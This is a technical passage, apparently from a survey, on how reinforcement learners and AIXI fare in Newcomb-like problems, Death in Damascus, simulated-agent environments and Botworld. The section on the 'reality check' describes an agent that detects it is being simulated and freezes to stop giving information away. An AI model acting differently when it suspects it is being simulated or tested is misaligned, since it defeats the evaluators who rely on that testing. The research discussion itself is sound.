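Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, reinforcement learning agents that estimate the reward that follows each action and increasingly pick the action with the highest estimate. A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Their main theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges, and that its chance of taking a clearly inferior action shrinks to zero. Under these assumptions, if the policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one.

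In their Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box. A learner that meets the conditions and converges ends up earning 5, half of what it could have earned.

The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, two actions pay

$$R(a_1) = 1 - 100\left(x - \tfrac12\right)^2, \qquad R(a_2) = -100\left(x - \tfrac12\right)^2,$$

where $x$ is the probability of taking $a_1$. Since $a_1$ always pays 1 more, the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which earns $-24$. The best policy takes $a_1$ with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5.

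A learner that explores less can do better. If it stops trying the alternatives, the theorem requires only that all the actions it still takes give equal reward. Any policy that always takes the same action, including one-boxing, meets this weaker condition. A learner that happened to settle on one-boxing early and never tried two boxes again could keep getting a reward of 10.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. But a learner may not reach it, and their simplest example of this is Death in Damascus, a problem that Gibbard and Harper published in the 1970s. Death is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts you will be. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, you get 0 if you meet Death and 10 if you don't,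 and Death chooses each city with the probability that you will. If you go to Aleppo with probability $x$, your expected reward is

$$x \cdot 10(1-x) + (1-x) \cdot 10x = 20x(1-x) .$$

Always going to the same city earns 0. An even mixture earns 5, the maximum, and is the only ratifiable policy.

One standard learner takes the action that looks best, except in a small and shrinking share of rounds, when it picks at random. It can't converge here, because it never gives the two cities equal probability. If it goes to its preferred city with probability 0.99, it earns about 0.2 in that round. Changing its preference doesn't help, even if it visits both cities equally often in the long run, because Death responds to the probabilities in each round.

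Softmax, another common learner, can mix actions. It chooses actions with higher estimates more often, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At high temperature it chooses almost at random, and as the temperature falls it concentrates on the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues tested softmax on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, for an average reward of about 6.7.

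They lowered the temperature as $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the round number, and ran at least 20,000 trials for each of many values of $\alpha$. They counted a trial as converged if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds, since a learner that always went there would value it at 5. The learner reliably found the right mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough.

Slow cooling doesn't always work, however. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and learning pushes the agent away from it whenever the agent comes close. They prove that a slowly cooling softmax learner almost surely never converges to that mixture. They suspect the same happens in a form of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the agent's probabilities and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, but they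 have only simulations to support this.

### AIXI over many rounds

AIXI weighs whole programs that could have produced its experience, instead of keeping an estimate for each action. This lets it do better than these learners in Newcomb's problem if it can play many times.

In most versions of the problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the player can't randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues note that this version is equivalent to an ordinary decision process. For example, a program can produce the same results as a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, without predicting anything. It waits for the action and then draws the contents of the box, with a 90 percent chance that they match the choice. The real predictor filled the box earlier, but the player sees the contents only after choosing, so every history has the same probability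 with the program as with the predictor. The program responds only to actions, so it is an ordinary environment and AIXI's bound applies. One-boxing in this environment pays 900,000 dollars on average, compared with 101,000 for two-boxing.

AIXI can learn this, but only if it tries one-boxing. As long as it takes both boxes, it finds the opaque one mostly empty, which also fits the hypothesis that the box is mostly empty whatever AIXI does. Ten trial rounds of one-boxing cost 10,000 dollars if that hypothesis is true. If the contents follow the choice and 90 rounds remain, the trials lead to a gain of about 72 million dollars. The trials are worth their cost if AIXI gives the link between choice and contents a probability above roughly 1 in 7,000. AIXI may never try one-boxing if its universal machine gives the link far less weight, or if few rounds are left.

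The version in which the reward depends on $p$ also becomes an ordinary environment for an agent that never randomises. The agent's $p$ is either 0 or 1 in each round, so one-boxing always gives a reward of 10 and two-boxing always gives 5. A short program can compute these rewards from the action, with no information about how AIXI works. AIXI can therefore learn to one-box and receive 10, in an environment where value-based learners tend towards 5.

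The two kinds of agent differ in how they explore. A learner that one-boxes at random in one round out of a hundred has $p = 0.01$. When it takes one box, that box is almost certainly empty, so one-boxing yields an average reward of 0.1, while two-boxing yields 5.1. AIXI tries one-boxing as part of a deterministic plan, so a predictor that knows the plan predicts each trial and fills the box for it.

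This works because the prediction is about the action AIXI then takes. It would fail in a game such as the Tempting Button, where the reward depends on what the agent would do in a different situation.

### A single round

If there is only one round, AIXI can't experiment, so its choice depends on what it already believes. Everitt and colleagues explain why Newcomb's problem has no proper formulation for an agent that stands outside its environment. The decision theory for such an agent requires a probability for each outcome given each action, but the problem doesn't specify whether to use the evidential or the causal probabilities, and the two give opposite answers.

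AIXI gets these probabilities from its programs. Some programs have the box full or empty whatever AIXI does, and others fill it exactly when AIXI one-boxes. Let $w$ be the share of the weight on programs that make the contents follow the action. With the payoffs of the original problem and a perfect predictor, one-boxing beats two-boxing by

$$1{,}000{,}000\,w - 1{,}000$$

dollars. AIXI one-boxes if $w$ is above one in a thousand.

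It is unclear which side of this threshold $w$ falls on. Suppose AIXI watched somebody seal the box an hour ago. A program that models the room and fixes the contents at that time fits AIXI's general experience of physics, while a program that fixes them only after AIXI acts needs an extra rule. If the rule adds ten bits and all else is equal, programs with the rule have 1,024 times less weight, and AIXI two-boxes. But AIXI may also have seen the predictor succeed with many other players, and a rule that matches contents to choices would explain that record.

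A program that simulates the players' brains would explain it too. This explanation fails in AIXI's own case, because every program AIXI considers takes AIXI's action as an input. No such program can compute both AIXI's choice and the forecast from a common cause, so AIXI can only treat the contents as independent of its action or as dependent on it.

Like the causal formula, AIXI's formula weighs hypotheses by the past and doesn't revise these weights for each action considered. Wyeth therefore treats AIXI as a causal decision theorist in the post *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, but doubts this is much of a handicap. A predictor usually has to run a program to find out what the program will do. A causal agent that can't tell whether it is the original or the predictor's simulation has a reason to one-box, since its choice in the simulation would cause the predictor to fill the box.

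Wyeth offers this argument tentatively, and it further assumes that the simulated agent cares about what the original will receive. An agent that maximises only its own reward signal has no reason to care, unless the simulation also passes on the original's payoff. AIXI poses an added difficulty because no program can simulate it.

Hoang gives an exact condition for evidential agents. The player gives probability $p$ to one-boxing. The predictor has the same prior beliefs, all the player's data and possibly more, and it fills the box with a probability equal to its own forecast. If the transparent box holds $r$, a full opaque box holds $R$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance that the player expects in the predictor's forecast, then one-boxing is better exactly when

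$$\frac{r}{R} \le \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)} .$$

The right-hand side measures how much more the predictor knows about the decision than the player does. If the predictor knows nothing more, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the evidential agent two-boxes. With the usual payoffs and $p = 0.5$, the agent one-boxes once the forecasts vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points.

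### Preparing for the prediction

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to decisions made over several steps, and compare the agents' decisions in variants of Newcomb's problem where the agent can act before choosing its boxes. In one variant, the agent can pay 300,000 dollars for a contract that fines it 2,000 dollars if it later takes both boxes. In another, it can look into the opaque box before choosing.

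| Problem | Evidential agent | Causal agent | What earns most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-boxes | Two-boxes | One-boxing |
| With a contract on offer before the prediction | Doesn't sign, one-boxes | Signs, one-boxes | One-boxing without signing |
| With a chance to look | Doesn't look, one-boxes | Doesn't mind looking, two-boxes | One-boxing, whether or not one looks |

The causal agent knows it would otherwise take both boxes, so it buys the contract and ends up with $700,000 instead of $1 million. The evidential agent avoids looking because it would take both boxes once it saw what was inside.

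The contract matters for AIXI because it makes a fact about the agent's policy part of the agent's history. A predictor who has never seen the agent's code can still see a signature, and AIXI can represent this as an ordinary consequence of signing and plan for it. Looking at the contents before choosing is still a problem, because they are then already fixed in every program that fits AIXI's experience, and taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more.

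Evidential theory also splits into two versions over several steps. An agent can treat only its next action as evidence about the hidden state, or it can treat its whole future policy as evidence. (Wyeth and Hutter class joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions along with its percepts, with the version that uses only the next action.)

In one version of the toxoplasmosis problem, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that uses its whole policy as evidence notes that it would not pet a kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that uses only its next action as evidence pays for the visit. Everitt and colleagues prove that it makes no difference to a causal agent whether it intervenes on one action or on the whole policy, because it never treats its actions as evidence about the hidden state.

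### AIXI in Damascus

AIXI need not lose any reward on Newcomb's problem once it has learned to one-box, because the best policy there is deterministic. Death in Damascus is harder for AIXI because, against a predictor that reads the policy, every deterministic agent earns 0 while an agent that tosses a fair coin earns 5. If AIXI always picks a single action, as its formula suggests, it earns less than the coin-tosser in every round.

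Applying this result to AIXI takes several assumptions. The predictor has to know AIXI's policy, so the environment can't be computable, and guarantees that rely on realizability no longer apply, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. In Damascus, though, AIXI would meet Death wherever it goes, and a short program that puts Death in the agent's city would fit every round. AIXI would come to expect 0 from either city, and it would earn 0 because neither action is any good, not because its beliefs are false.

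The argument also requires that AIXI not randomise. AIXI's definition allows any action that is tied for best, so a version that breaks ties with a fair coin still counts as AIXI. If that version ever found the two cities exactly equal, it could escape Death for a while. But nothing in AIXI's formula would keep it at the even mixture. After a few escapes, chance differences in its experience would make one city look slightly better, and it would then go with certainty to that city, where Death would be waiting.

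Another assumption is that the predictor can't foresee the coin toss. Bell and colleagues consider this realistic for AI systems, since someone who knows a program's source code may know its action probabilities without knowing which action it will draw. But most programs draw random numbers from a deterministic procedure that starts from a seed. A predictor with both the code and the seed would know the result in advance, so the coin-tosser would also earn 0.

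The available actions matter too. Suppose AIXI could leave the decision to an external coin toss that the predictor can't foresee. Choosing the coin would be a deterministic action that yields 5 on average, and AIXI could learn to choose it. The coin-tosser's advantage in the original game therefore comes from a source of randomness that AIXI doesn't have or use.

This game treats all deterministic agents alike, including embedded ones, so it doesn't target AIXI. Randomising can also do worse than acting deterministically. In many versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to toss a coin. A coin-tosser then earns 500 dollars on average, while a player who reliably one-boxes earns a million. Whether AIXI falls behind on average depends on how much weight each kind of environment gets.

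Hoang states as an equation the assumption that keeps such games out of AIXI's framework. For any action $X$ and any two probabilities $p$ and $q$ of taking it,

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid X,\ P(X) = p] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid X,\ P(X) = q] .$$

In Damascus, the two sides differ. The average reward for going to Aleppo is 9 if the agent had a 10 percent chance of going there, and 1 if it had a 90 percent chance.

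In Hoang's own setting, these probabilities belong to the agent's belief-forming part, which is uncertain about what its decision-making part will do. Hoang concludes from the problem with $n$ boxes that an agent may or may not make the choice its own beliefs favour in a given problem, and that no decision algorithm can guarantee that it will in every problem.

### An agent that compares policies

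One remedy is to evaluate whole policies instead of individual actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small agent that does this. The agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment. A Bayesian agent gives every possibility a probability and averages over them, while an infra-Bayesian agent may leave some possibilities without probabilities and prepare for the worst of those.

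For each candidate policy $\pi$, the agent has a set $\Psi(\pi)$ of ways to evaluate it, and it chooses

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{(\lambda,\mu,b)\,\in\,\Psi(\pi)} \big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b\big) .$$

Here $f$ is the total reward, $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, and $\lambda$ is a scale factor. The offset $b$ records the value of possibilities that observations have ruled out, so the agent's later choices stay consistent with its original plan. Since $\Psi$ may depend on $\pi$, the formula can represent a predictor that reads the policy. If $\Psi(\pi)$ contains a single probability distribution, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$, the rule reduces to ordinary expected reward.

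In their Newcomb problem, the transparent box holds 1 and a full opaque box holds 10. A predictor of accuracy $\alpha$ forecasts one-boxing with probability $p(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha)$, where $p$ is again the agent's probability of one-boxing. The expected reward is therefore

$$10\big[p(2\alpha-1) + (1-\alpha)\big] + (1-p) .$$

The expected reward rises with $p$ if $\alpha$ is above 0.55 and falls if it is below. The agent one-boxed above the threshold and two-boxed below it, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the optimum. With a perfect predictor, that average is 10, compared with 1 for an agent that always two-boxes. Aryal and colleagues report that the same method also finds the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus, where the agent has to choose between actions at random.

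These successes don't depend on preparing for the worst, because the agent knew every payoff and the predictor's accuracy. Any agent that calculated the expected reward of each policy from the same information would do equally well.

The worst-case rule matters in the other tests, which use slot machines with two arms. In one, the agent knows only that the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent may pull the first arm and average as little as 0.3, but only if it has certain priors. With a uniform prior, it would also pull the second arm.

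In another test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the agent sometimes loses 1,000 when it pulls the better arm. The table shows the median regret, with the rate of catastrophes in brackets. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the world. The Bayesian agent here always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

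| Chance of a risky world | Bayesian agent's prior for it | Regret of infra-Bayesian agent | Regret of Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 (4%) | 9.6 (4%) |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6 (4%) | 609.6 (65%) |
| 1% | 1% | 39.6 (0%) | 0.4 (1.5%) |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than the Bayesian agent if the Bayesian agent is badly wrong about the risk. If the Bayesian agent has the right prior, the two tie in the risky setting, and the infra-Bayesian agent has about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's median regret in the safe one. This agrees with the reasoning behind AIXI's bound. The arms respond only to the agent's pulls, so both settings are ordinary environments, and no agent has a higher expected reward than a Bayesian agent that plans ahead with the true probabilities as its prior.

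Aryal and colleagues did not compare their agent with AIXI or an approximation of it. Their implementation handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, a small set of hypotheses and no changing state, and it searches a finite list of candidate policies. The agent also did not need to learn in the Newcomb tests, and the researchers did not test whether it could discover from experience that something in its environment was predicting it.

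## Environments that simulate the agent in situations it never meets

AIXI can learn to one-box in repeated plays of Newcomb's problem because the prediction is about an action that AIXI then takes. Other environments base rewards on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an obstacle course. In an ordinary course, spikes appear when a player steps on a certain button, and the player eventually learns to avoid the button. Their "oracular" course has no button, and spikes appear if the player would have stepped on one had it been there. The spikes may look random to a player who considers only what has happened.

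### An average over environments that can run the agent

When an extended environment computes the percept $\mu(\pi, h)$ that follows a history $h$, it may run a copy of the agent $\pi$ on any history, not only $h$. Rewinding an ordinary environment and sending the agent down a second path would not have the same effect, because the agent would remember the first path and might act differently.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence carries over easily, since it needs only a total reward for each agent in each environment. Alexander and colleagues define

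$$\Upsilon_{ext}(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi ,$$

where the sum runs over all computable extended environments in which every computable agent's total reward converges to a number between $-1$ and 1. Like the ordinary measure, this one is incomputable. Legg and Joel Veness approximate the ordinary measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and Alexander and colleagues suggest that the same technique would work for theirs.

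They argue that an agent needs self-reflection to get a high average, meaning that it must take its own hypothetical behaviour into account. They compare this to a game whose rules depend on what is in a box. The player may open the box without penalty, and a player who looks inside has an advantage. In an extended environment the rules depend on the player, so a player should gain by examining itself. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

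### Two agents that no ordinary environment can tell apart

A history is possible for a deterministic agent if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken at that point. The agent's policy also specifies an action after each impossible history, but these actions never affect its score in an ordinary environment. Two agents that act alike after every history possible for them therefore get the same score in every ordinary environment.

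Alexander and colleagues' Proposition 6 shows that such agents can score differently in an extended environment. Let $a$ and $b$ be two actions, and let $g$ be the history in which the agent receives a percept with reward 0, does $b$, and receives the same percept again. The environment first simulates the agent on $g$, then gives an initial reward of 1 if the agent would do $a$ next, and 0 otherwise. All later rewards are 0.

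One agent might always do $a$, while another does $a$ except after $g$, where it does $b$. Neither agent opens with $b$, so neither reaches $g$. They behave identically in any ordinary environment, but in this environment the first scores 1 and the second 0.

AIXI's optimality does not help it in such an environment. In the proof of the bound, each history is weighted by the probability that the policy's own actions lead to it, which is zero for impossible histories. Changing AIXI's actions after those histories would therefore leave its universal intelligence the same.

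This leaves many of a policy's actions unconstrained. Suppose there are two actions and two possible percepts, and the agent acts three times, each time after receiving a percept. A policy must then specify an action for each of 42 histories, but any one deterministic agent can reach only 14 of them. The other 28 actions can vary without changing how the agent behaves, so $2^{28}$ policies, or about 268 million, share each way of behaving. If one of them is optimal in the ordinary sense, all of them are, but an extended environment can reward them differently.

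AIXI's step-by-step formula is more specific because it takes past actions as given, so it selects an action even after a history that AIXI would never produce. It chooses the action that would earn the most from then on if that history had really occurred. But the environment in Proposition 6 gives a reward at the start that depends on which action the agent would select after such a history, and the formula does not include that reward.

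### The Tempting Button

No agent could learn anything useful in that environment, because the only reward that matters comes before the first action. In the Tempting Button, Alexander and colleagues' best-known example, the agent gets a reward on every turn. It moves from room to room, and a quarter of the rooms contain a button. If there is a button, the agent gets 1 for pushing it and $-1$ for leaving it alone. If there is no button, the agent's action doesn't affect the reward. Instead, the environment simulates the agent on the same history with a button in the current room, and gives $-1$ if the agent would push it and 1 if it would not.

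Pushing a button that is really there earns 2 more than leaving it alone, and the push itself has no later consequences. But the two consistent policies earn, on average per turn,

$$\text{always push: } 0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5, \qquad \text{never push: } -0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5 .$$

More generally, an agent that pushes a fraction $q$ of the buttons it meets, and would push the same fraction of the imagined ones, earns $0.5 - q$ per turn.

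Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 turns each, with five random seeds. Q-learning keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action after each observation, and DQN replaces that table with a neural network. A2C and PPO directly raise the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. The last column of the results table gives the rate of pushing, calculated from each score with the formula above.

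| Agent | Average reward per turn | Equivalent rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $-0.449$ | 95% |
| DQN | $-0.467$ | 97% |
| A2C | $-0.498$ | nearly 100% |
| PPO | $-0.242$ | 74% |

All four did worse than an agent that pushes at random, which would average 0.

Similar agents quickly learned to take only the opaque box in a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, which Alexander and colleagues included in the first version of their paper (October 2021). The environment predicted each agent's choice by running a copy with the same training, and the researchers had modified the agents so that identically trained copies always act alike. The prediction therefore always matched the choice, and the agents could observe that taking only the opaque box earned more reward. (Value-based learners tend to take both boxes when the prediction depends on their action probabilities instead.)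 In the Tempting Button, by contrast, the copy faces a button while the agent faces an empty room, so the agent never observes the choice that determines its reward.

These results do not show that AIXI would fail. The four algorithms choose an action from the current observation and what they have learned in training, without consulting a record of what they did in earlier rooms. An agent that remembers its whole history might notice that it is punished in empty rooms during periods when it pushes buttons.

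The agent might consider the hypothesis that an empty room gives a reward of $-1$ if the agent pushed the last button it saw, and $1$ if it didn't. This describes an ordinary environment, so AIXI includes it among its hypotheses. On average, three empty rooms follow each room with a button. Under this hypothesis, an agent that leaves a button alone loses 2 immediately but gains 2 in each of the three empty rooms, or 6 in total. If the agent gives the hypothesis probability $w$ and otherwise expects its pushes to have no later effects, leaving the button alone is worthwhile when $6w > 2$, or $w > 1/3$. The threshold is lower if many turns remain, because the agent can use what it learns from the trial.

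However, the hypothesis is only roughly right. Suppose the agent pushed the last button but now plans not to push the next one. The simulated copy follows the same plan, so the empty rooms between the two buttons already give a reward of 1, while the hypothesis predicts $-1$. A program that predicted every reward exactly would have to compute AIXI's own policy, which is uncomputable.

The environment draws its rooms from a pseudo-random generator, which is a program, so AIXI could eventually learn to predict which rooms have buttons. In an empty room, the environment would then be simulating what AIXI would do if it found a button where it was almost certain there was none. AIXI's action would depend on which of its hypotheses were consistent with seeing the button. AIXI's optimality hardly constrains its actions after such improbable histories, since they contribute almost nothing to the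 average reward it maximizes. Whether AIXI would learn to leave the button alone is an open question.

An agent with a fixed rule against pushing buttons averages 0.5 per turn here without reflecting. It would lose in an ordinary environment with the same buttons and a fixed reward for empty rooms, so its success in this game doesn't show greater intelligence.

### An agent that freezes when simulated

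An agent's behaviour after impossible histories doesn't affect its ordinary score, so it can be changed without changing the score. Alexander and colleagues propose one such change, the reality check, which turns a deterministic agent $\pi$ into a new agent $\pi_{RC}$. Before acting, $\pi_{RC}$ checks that it would have taken each action in its history. If so, it does what $\pi$ would do. Otherwise it freezes, and from then on repeats the action that $\pi$ takes after the first percept. The 2021 version of the paper describes the frozen agent as one that concludes it must be a simulation and stops giving away information.

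The reality check provably changes nothing in an ordinary environment. The environment gives the same first percept to an agent with the check and to the same agent without it, and both respond alike because there are no past actions to check. Their histories then match, so the environment gives them the same next percept. Each later history contains only actions the agent took, so the check never fails. Even in an extended environment, the agent freezes only in simulations. The theorem covers every deterministic agent, so AIXI with a reality check has the same universal intelligence as AIXI without one.

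What an agent would do in situations it never meets can still affect its rewards in extended environments. One example, Ignore Rewards, gives 1 if the agent acts as it would have acted had all its past rewards been 0, and $-1$ otherwise. This rule is close to paradoxical, since an agent that learns to ignore rewards does so because of rewards. The behaviour of a Q-learner with a reality check depends on rewards, so it eventually takes an action it would not have taken had they all been 0. From then on, the agent could not have produced the history with the rewards set to 0, so the reality check makes the simulated copy repeat its first action forever. The environment then rewards the agent for that one action, which a Q-learner easily discovers.

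The reality check makes the Q-learner's simulated behaviour simpler, which also makes the environment simpler, but the Q-learner learns nothing about itself. The check doesn't help in the Tempting Button, where the simulated history differs from the real one only in its last observation. The agent took every action in that history, so the copy passes the check and pushes the button as before.

In a January 2022 version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues tested the reality check on 25 extended environments and their opposites, which reverse the sign of every reward, so an agent that ignores its percepts averages 0. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and they used five random seeds.

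| Agent | Average score | With reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simple rule | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 0.07 | 0.33 |

All four learning algorithms improved, but a trivial agent scored highest. It takes the first available action that has never led to a punishment after the current observation. Alexander and colleagues attribute this result to the simplicity of their environments, which suggests that high scores on the benchmark are weak evidence of intelligence.

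For the final version, they made the tests harder by combining extended environments with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They compare the combination to a video game with joysticks that differ only in colour. All of them move the cart equally well, but the extended environment penalises the player for using the wrong one, giving a reward of $-1$ for a step that would normally give 1.

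One combination used Ignore Rewards, and the other used the environment that rewards an agent for acting as a copy of itself with half the learning rate would. The researchers ran DQN and PPO on each combination for 10,000 episodes, with and without the reality check, and repeated everything with 10 random seeds. The reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both combinations. But the researchers expected it to help in environments like these two, so the experiment does not test its effect on average performance over all extended environments.

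In the January version, the researchers conjectured, but did not prove, that the reality check raises that average for most agents that are good at ordinary tasks. In the final version, they limited the conjecture to environments that may simulate impossible histories, and called a higher overall average plausible if the universal machine is a natural one. An environment could also punish agents whose copies appear to freeze. The researchers considered such environments contrived and expected them to have less weight, but their weight again depends on the choice of machine.

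In *Pseudo-visibility*, Alexander and Pedersen (2022) give an agent direct information about its hypothetical behaviour. They want computer-controlled game characters to ignore certain visible players. During training, the environment penalises a character for acting differently than it would if the player were invisible. A guard may still react to the player and accept the penalty to save a treasure. To help the character learn, a wrapper program adds to each observation the action the character would take with the player erased, so the character only has to learn to copy that action. Alexander and Pedersen argue informally that the wrapper should improve performance, but say they don't know how to state this as a theorem.

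A similar wrapper would probably not be enough in the Tempting Button. In each empty room, the wrapper could tell the agent that it would have pushed a button there, but by then no action in that room can change the reward. The agent would have to change what it does in other rooms, where pushing always looks better.

### Whether any agent has the highest extended score

AIXI has the highest ordinary score because the average over ordinary environments equals the score in one mixture environment. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that under mild conditions this equality holds for any measure that averages over ordinary environments with fixed weights. In a single ordinary environment with a finite lifetime, one can find the best action after every history by working backwards from the last step, as AIXI's formula does.

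Extended environments can also be averaged into one, but the result is still an extended environment, where an action after one history can change the rewards after others. This makes working backwards unreliable. In the Tempting Button, an agent that works backwards pushes every button. An agent has to compare whole policies instead, as Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent does for problems whose state doesn't change.

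With strict enough limits on the environments, some policy must have the highest average score. Suppose every environment lasts three turns, with two actions and two percepts, and simulates the agent only on histories of that length or shorter. There are then $2^{42}$ deterministic policies, about 4.4 trillion, so at least one has the highest average. That policy is a finite table, so a program can contain it. Without such limits, the scores still have a least upper bound, because none can exceed 1, but perhaps no computable agent reaches it. Alexander and colleagues neither identify a best agent nor prove that one exists.

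The best agent under the extended measure could differ from AIXI even if impossible histories played no part, because the measure gives much more weight to games against capable opponents. An ordinary environment has to contain its opponent's program, and each bit the program adds halves the environment's weight. An extended environment can use a copy of the agent instead. Alexander's *Extended subdomains* gives the example of rock-paper-scissors against a copy that trains twice as much as the original. That environment takes 10 or 20 lines of code, however complex the agent is.

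AIXI has no score under the extended measure because it has no program for the environments to run. Replacing the program with an oracle that reports the agent's actions would not fully solve the problem, because an environment that works for every computable agent may never respond to an incomputable one.

For example, an environment could number all programs and run each on its own number. For each program, it simulates the agent being asked for the opposite of the program's output, which may be 0 or 1. It returns its first percept only once it has found a wrong answer. Every computable agent gives a wrong answer, because some program on the list computes the agent's own answers, and for that program the agent names the output instead of its opposite. An agent with a halting oracle could answer every question correctly, and the environment would then search forever. To include such agents,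 one would first have to decide which environments to leave out.

The measure also requires extended environments to respond in the same way to all programs with the same policy. Otherwise, programs with the same policy could get different scores, and $\Upsilon_{ext}(\pi)$ would have no definite value.

The software that Alexander and colleagues provide with the paper is less strict. It includes an environment that counts the steps an agent's program takes to choose an action and rewards quick responses. Two programs with the same policy can earn different rewards there if one is faster, so a measure that included this environment would have to score programs instead of policies.

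## Environments that require the agent to change its own code

An agent can issue the right commands and still lose if the environment also checks the program that issued them. Nate Soares's 2014 Precommitment game is an example. A robot in the game gets the large reward only if it rewrites part of its own code, and AIXItl has no action that does this.

The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid world that Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI. MIRI presented Botworld as a toy environment for studying agents that modify themselves. According to *Exploring Botworld*, the purpose is to test theoretical agents on awkward cases, such as when somebody reads an agent's source code. Each robot has a register machine, a simple computer whose memory is a row of numbered registers. Register 0 holds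 the running program, register 1 holds its input, and register 2 holds its output, which is the robot's next command. Robots can inspect each other's registers.

### The trade with Omega

The player programs a robot called Rob, which starts in the left of two cells with cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. The game lasts five steps, and the player's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end. Omega has shields, so Rob can't destroy it in time to take its cargo. But Omega is programmed to swap cargoes with a robot that has committed itself to the trade.

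| Step | Rob | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves to the right cell | Waits |
| 2 | Puts its first eight registers in order | Checks them |
| 3 | Drops the 1-dollar cargo | Drops the 100-dollar cargo if the check succeeded |
| 4 | Lifts the 100-dollar cargo | Can lift the 1-dollar cargo |
| 5 | Moves back to the left cell | |

Omega predicts whether Rob will drop its cargo by looking for a fixed pattern in Rob's first eight registers. It doesn't simulate Rob, since that might mean simulating a gigantic AIXItl. Register 3 must be empty, and register 4 must contain the command to drop the cargo. Register 5 must hold a loop that waits for the next step and then starts register 6, which copies the command into the output and starts register 7. Register 7 must hold another waiting loop, which may start any other register when it ends. If Rob's registers match this pattern, Rob will clearly drop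 its cargo in the next step and do nothing else. The check is meant to reject every robot that would break the bargain, though it also rejects some that would have kept it.

A small program that comes with Botworld gets the full 100 dollars. It writes the pattern and arranges for the last waiting loop to start the instructions for lifting the cargo and going home.

### Why AIXItl earns one dollar

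Soares then imagines AIXItl running on Rob's machine, with register 1 as its input channel and register 2 as its output channel. Since AIXItl has to learn the rules, the game repeats as often as needed, and Rob's memory carries over between games. AIXItl can issue every command the small program issues. But Omega finds AIXItl's own program where the pattern should be, so Omega keeps its cargo. The most Rob can bring home is the dollar it started with, however long AIXItl trains and however large $l$ and $t$ are.

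AIXItl writes to many registers because it needs memory for its calculations, but it chooses only the contents of the output register for their consequences. Its programming determines what it writes to the others.

AIXItl copies the action of its most promising program, on the assumption that acting like a program earns what the program would earn. This assumption holds in every ordinary environment, but not in Botworld. Even if AIXItl ran the winning program internally and copied its commands one by one, Omega would still refuse to trade.

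Once the five commands have failed to bring in Omega's cargo, AIXI eliminates every hypothesis that predicted they would succeed. It can eventually predict, correctly, that no sequence of commands earns it more than 1 dollar, so its loss is not a failure to learn. The result doesn't contradict AIXI's bound because the small program is in a different ordinary environment, where the same commands earn 100 dollars.

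Like AIXItl, a Q-learner or a program that moves at random would fail Omega's task if it could write only to its output register.

### Choosing the program from outside

Critics of the argument replied that AIXItl could win if it chose Rob's program rather than running as that program. Suppose AIXItl runs on a computer outside Botworld, submits the contents of Rob's registers before each game, and receives the score afterwards. The program text is then an action, which makes the game an ordinary computable environment. AIXItl could have Rob inspect Omega's code in one game and use the result in the next, so it wouldn't have to guess Omega's pattern.

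Soares agrees that AIXItl could write a winning program from outside the world. But he says any agent people actually build will be inside it, and he claims only that, among such agents, AIXItl is not superior to every other program within the same limits on length and time. Even in ordinary environments, Hutter's guarantee for AIXItl is narrower than superiority to every such program.

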